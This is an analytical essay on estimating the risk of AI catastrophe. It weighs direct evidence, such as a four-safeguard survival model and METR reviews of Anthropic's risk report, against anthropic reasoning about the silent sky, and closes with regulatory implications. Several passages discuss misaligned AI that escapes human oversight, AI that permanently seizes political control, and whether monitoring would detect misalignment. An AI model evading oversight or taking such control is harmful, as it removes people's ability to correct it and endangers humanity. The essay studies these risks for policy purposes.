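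California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, California's SB 53 already requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. These duties help the public see how much risk a developer accepts, but the developer still chooses the amount. They also give officials clear grounds for enforcement, since an official can check whether a company published a document or reported an incident.

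Amodei wants federal law to go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, placing outside evaluators inside companies, limiting how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and slowing development at the frontier. He thinks developers and governments can make the risks very small by choosing well, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

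The fate of other civilizations is still relevant to ours, because they would have had choices too, and if AI were the reason for a low q, those choices must usually have turned out badly. Amodei's view does support giving more weight to what we know about our own choices, just as a patient with detailed test results relies less on the average survival rate for a disease, and nobody even knows the average for civilizations.

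In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that Amodei's measures would make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower development. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, it would probably also require an international agreement. The group's forecasters estimate that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how hard alignment is and what rival countries would do, and better evidence on either question would help settle the argument.

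### Direct estimates of the danger

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk by asking how humanity might survive. They consider four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
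- Oversight: some AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Each estimate of success assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. Cappelen and colleagues work it out for several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
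|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's because their four moderate disagreements multiply together. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%, because even someone who gives a plateau an 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get a lower figure.

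They find such confidence hard to justify because any safety technique depends on fallible people and equipment, small risks add up over time, and developers tend to use each gain in safety to build something more powerful. But a reader could reasonably be 75% confident. They also acknowledge that the list of safeguards may be incomplete. A fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. The 5% figure is therefore more useful for challenging people who dismiss the danger than for measuring it.

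An analyst also has to check what an estimate covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates literal extinction from the collapse of civilization, and treats existential catastrophe as a range of outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out a future in which AI holds political control but people remain fairly free in their personal lives. If that control were permanent, it would be an AI catastrophe as defined here, so their figures are too low for our purpose by an unknown amount. Cappelen and colleagues also look thousands of years ahead, while a laboratory usually wants to know about the next model.

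They mention the Great Filter only in a footnote, where they suggest that their work on AI risk might be relevant to it. Their estimates do not use the silence of the sky as evidence, so an analyst can start from their method and add that evidence without counting it twice.

Personal warnings are another kind of evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly accused AI companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views within days and that other researchers at Anthropic supported them. People inside these companies know things that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously. But colleagues who read and discuss the same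 papers don't form their views independently, so ten of them agreeing is much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations would be.

Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks confident predictions of extinction are irresponsible. He argues that today's systems improve parts of themselves under human direction, which is far from self-sustaining improvement. This gives some reason to expect a technical plateau for the near future. Cappelen and colleagues respond to such arguments by saying that the limits of present methods matter more over decades than over millennia.

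The closest thing to an inspection comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without wider access to its systems or data.

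METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

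So the public can't fully check the direct evidence either. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge both the conclusions and the evaluators. People can fix these problems by opening records and running experiments, but they can't settle the probability that life arises on a planet, or the choice between SSA and SIA, that way.

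### Adding the anthropic evidence to a direct estimate

Someone who wants to use both kinds of evidence can combine them in four steps:

1. Estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from direct evidence alone, and state the period it covers.
2. Divide all the probability among the four outcomes described earlier: controlled expansion (A), expanding takeover (B), AI catastrophe without expansion (C) and no expansion for other reasons (D). B and C must add up to the direct estimate.
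3. Calculate the probability of B plus C under each rule for reasoning from one's own existence.
4. Multiply each result by your credence in that rule, and add them up.

Suppose the direct estimate is 15%. We have already seen that SIA can turn it into about 2.5%, 17% or 63%, depending on how the probability is divided. If you give SIA a credence of 20%, and otherwise leave the estimate at 15%, the results are much closer together. (Ordinary updating on the silence moves the estimate by only a fraction of a point for someone who is very unsure how often life arises.)

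| Division (A, B, C, D) | AI catastrophe under SIA | Average with 20% credence in SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 14.5%, 0.5%, 25% | 2.5% | about 12.5% |
| 60%, 10%, 5%, 25% | 17% | about 15% |
| 80%, 5%, 10%, 5% | 63% | about 25% |

In the last row, for example, the average is 0.2 × 63% + 0.8 × 15%, or 24.6%.

An analyst who can't choose between the three divisions should average them before applying SIA, which gives roughly 67%, 10%, 5% and 18%. SIA then raises the risk to about 22%, and the final average is about 16%. The doomsday argument can be included in the same way. Under SSA with only humans in the reference class, birth rank raised the estimate in the middle row to 37%. Moving five percentage points of credence from the ordinary result to that version of SSA gives a final figure of about 16% for the middle row.

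These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in the direct estimate. If the moderate optimist in the earlier table gives oversight a 10% chance of working instead of 50%, their estimate of the risk rises from about 6% to 11%. An analyst will therefore often learn more from a month studying oversight than from a month studying SIA. The exception is someone in the last row, who believes that AI is the most likely reason for a civilization not to spread into space. For that person, the anthropic evidence adds ten percentage points, which is too much to ignore.

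The procedure is least suitable for people who care mainly about the galaxy's distant future, because for them the stakes can cancel SIA's shift. This cancellation doesn't apply to most governments, because they are responsible for people alive now.

### Whether an extreme theory takes over

A common objection to averaging is that it gives too much influence to the theory with the most extreme implications. SIA can favor one hypothesis over another by a factor of 10²¹, so even a very small credence in SIA might seem enough to determine the result.

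Whether this happens depends on the order of the calculation. In the procedure above, each rule first produces a probability, which can't exceed 100%, and these are then averaged. With a 20% credence in SIA and a direct estimate of 15%, the average must lie between 12% and 32%, however extreme SIA's weights are. With a credence of one in a million, SIA could barely move the estimate.

The objection succeeds if you mix the weights before turning them into probabilities. For the person in the last row of the table, SIA multiplies the weights of C and D by 100. Mixing these weights with the ordinary ones, again with 20% credence in SIA, gives an AI risk of about 54% instead of 25%. If the multiplier were 10²¹, even a one-in-a-million credence in SIA would give an AI risk of 67%, the same as SIA alone.

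Mixing in that order seems to be a mistake. SIA's influence then grows with the number of observers counted, even though that number is evidence for the hypotheses SIA favors only if SIA is correct. Someone who doubts SIA should be able to keep that doubt however large the numbers become.

Extreme theories can still dominate a decision if an official adds up the expected deaths on every inhabited planet. A theory that implies 100 times as many planets then gets 100 times the weight, even if its probability is modest. A regulator with authority over one country has no reason to do that sum. An altruist who wants to help people everywhere might, and would then have to decide whether to limit how much one doubtful theory can count.

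The opposite objection is that leaving out the anthropic evidence treats SIA as certainly false, which is a strong position on a question that still divides philosophers. The objection seems right as a point about one person's beliefs. If you give SIA a 20% credence and accept the last row of the table, then to be consistent you should believe the risk is about 25%, not 15%.

But an institution can leave evidence out without judging whether it is true. Courts often refuse to hear secondhand testimony that a sensible person would give some weight, because the other side can't question the original witness. A regulator might exclude evidence from the silent sky for similar reasons. It would then have to accept that its official estimate will sometimes differ from what its staff believe.

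### What a regulator could use

Some people think this evidence should make developers and governments more cautious, some think it should have no influence, and others would use it only as a prompt to look for neglected risks. A regulator has to explain its decisions in public, let others check them, and apply them to one model at a time, and the three positions differ in how well they meet those demands.

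The case for more caution begins with Grace's finding that several rules for anthropic reasoning all raise the estimated risk of extinction. A responsible official should not dismiss that warning just because it comes from an unusual source. The warning is also most useful where direct evidence is weak, and METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An official who accepts the anthropic evidence should change the estimate of danger but not the level of risk they will tolerate. Suppose a government will accept a 20% risk of catastrophe over a century, a figure that is far too high but makes the arithmetic easy. If the evidence raises the estimated risk from 15% to 25%, the risk exceeds that limit and the government should act. If the government also lowered its limit to 10% because of the evidence, it would be counting the same evidence twice.

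The silence could also justify a lower tolerance for risk by raising the stakes. If life almost never gets this far, humanity may be the only civilization in a very large region of space, and its extinction would leave that region empty for a very long time. Someone who values the long-term future should then accept less risk, even if the probability of disaster is unchanged. This argument relies on an early filter, while the argument for a higher estimate of that probability relies on a late one, so an official can't give both full weight.

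This would be hard to explain to the public. Two officials could agree on a direct estimate of 15% and a 20% credence in SIA but still arrive at 12.5% and 25% because they disagree about whether a dangerous AI would leave its home planet. A developer could use the lower figure to ask for weaker rules. Nobody could check either figure, because both depend on a philosophical choice that no experiment seems able to settle and on a division of outcomes for which there are no data.

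A decision about a single release is harder still, because every model tested in the same week would get the same adjustment, so the silence can't help a regulator tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Suppose a particular release contributes 0.1 percentage points to an overall risk of 15%. If the overall risk rose to 25% and every release's contribution grew in proportion, this one would contribute about 0.17 points. But the extra risk might come entirely from much more powerful systems that nobody has built yet. METR called the current risk low because the models weren't capable enough, and the silence isn't evidence that they are more capable. If the anthropic evidence should directly influence any decisions, it should be those about the whole field, such as how much to spend on safety research or how fast to let capabilities grow.

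Giving this evidence no weight avoids all these difficulties. A regulator can publish test results, ask outside evaluators to repeat them, and block one model while allowing another. It can also be cautious without mentioning other civilizations. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* describes Cappelen and colleagues as reversing the usual starting point, so that a decision-maker first assumes powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways humanity could be saved. A regulator could do much the same by requiring developers to show which safeguard they rely on and why it should work.

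The weakness of this position is that direct evidence can be wrong in ways that direct study won't reveal. Evaluators look for the dangers they have thought of. If they have missed one that ruins most civilizations, a framework based only on their tests won't cover it.

Using the silence to prompt questions answers part of that worry. An AI catastrophe can explain an empty sky only if it is permanent and leaves behind nothing that expands. That suggests asking about dangers that come well before superintelligence, such as a war that begins when rival governments let AI run their weapons. Another question is whether a fairly limited AI system could help a government or a company take irreversible control. Cappelen and colleagues leave the mildest form of AI control out of their estimates, and a regulator could ask whether developers' safety frameworks also omit it.

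A regulator can defend such questions in public, because they are reasonable whether or not SIA is true. Others can check whether a developer has answered them. The questions can also matter for a single release, such as a model meant for military use.

Skeptics can fairly object that a good list of neglected risks doesn't require astronomy, and that a prompt to search for such risks, with no number attached, could justify almost any amount of work. The prompt can also support developing AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the argument that civilizations face a "survival filter" and that humanity needs advanced AI to survive the other dangers it has created. A fair search would therefore have to include disasters that AI might prevent.

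Even so, the search could produce findings that the other two positions need. The averaging procedure gave such different answers mainly because nobody knows how likely AI is to ruin a civilization without spreading into space. Engineers and military analysts can study that question directly. If they found that any AI able to cause a permanent catastrophe could also build and launch probes, and probably would, the person in the last row of the table should move toward the first row, where SIA lowers the estimate. If they found a plausible way for weaker systems to do permanent damage, a regulator would have a specific danger to test for and could act on it without taking a position on SIA.
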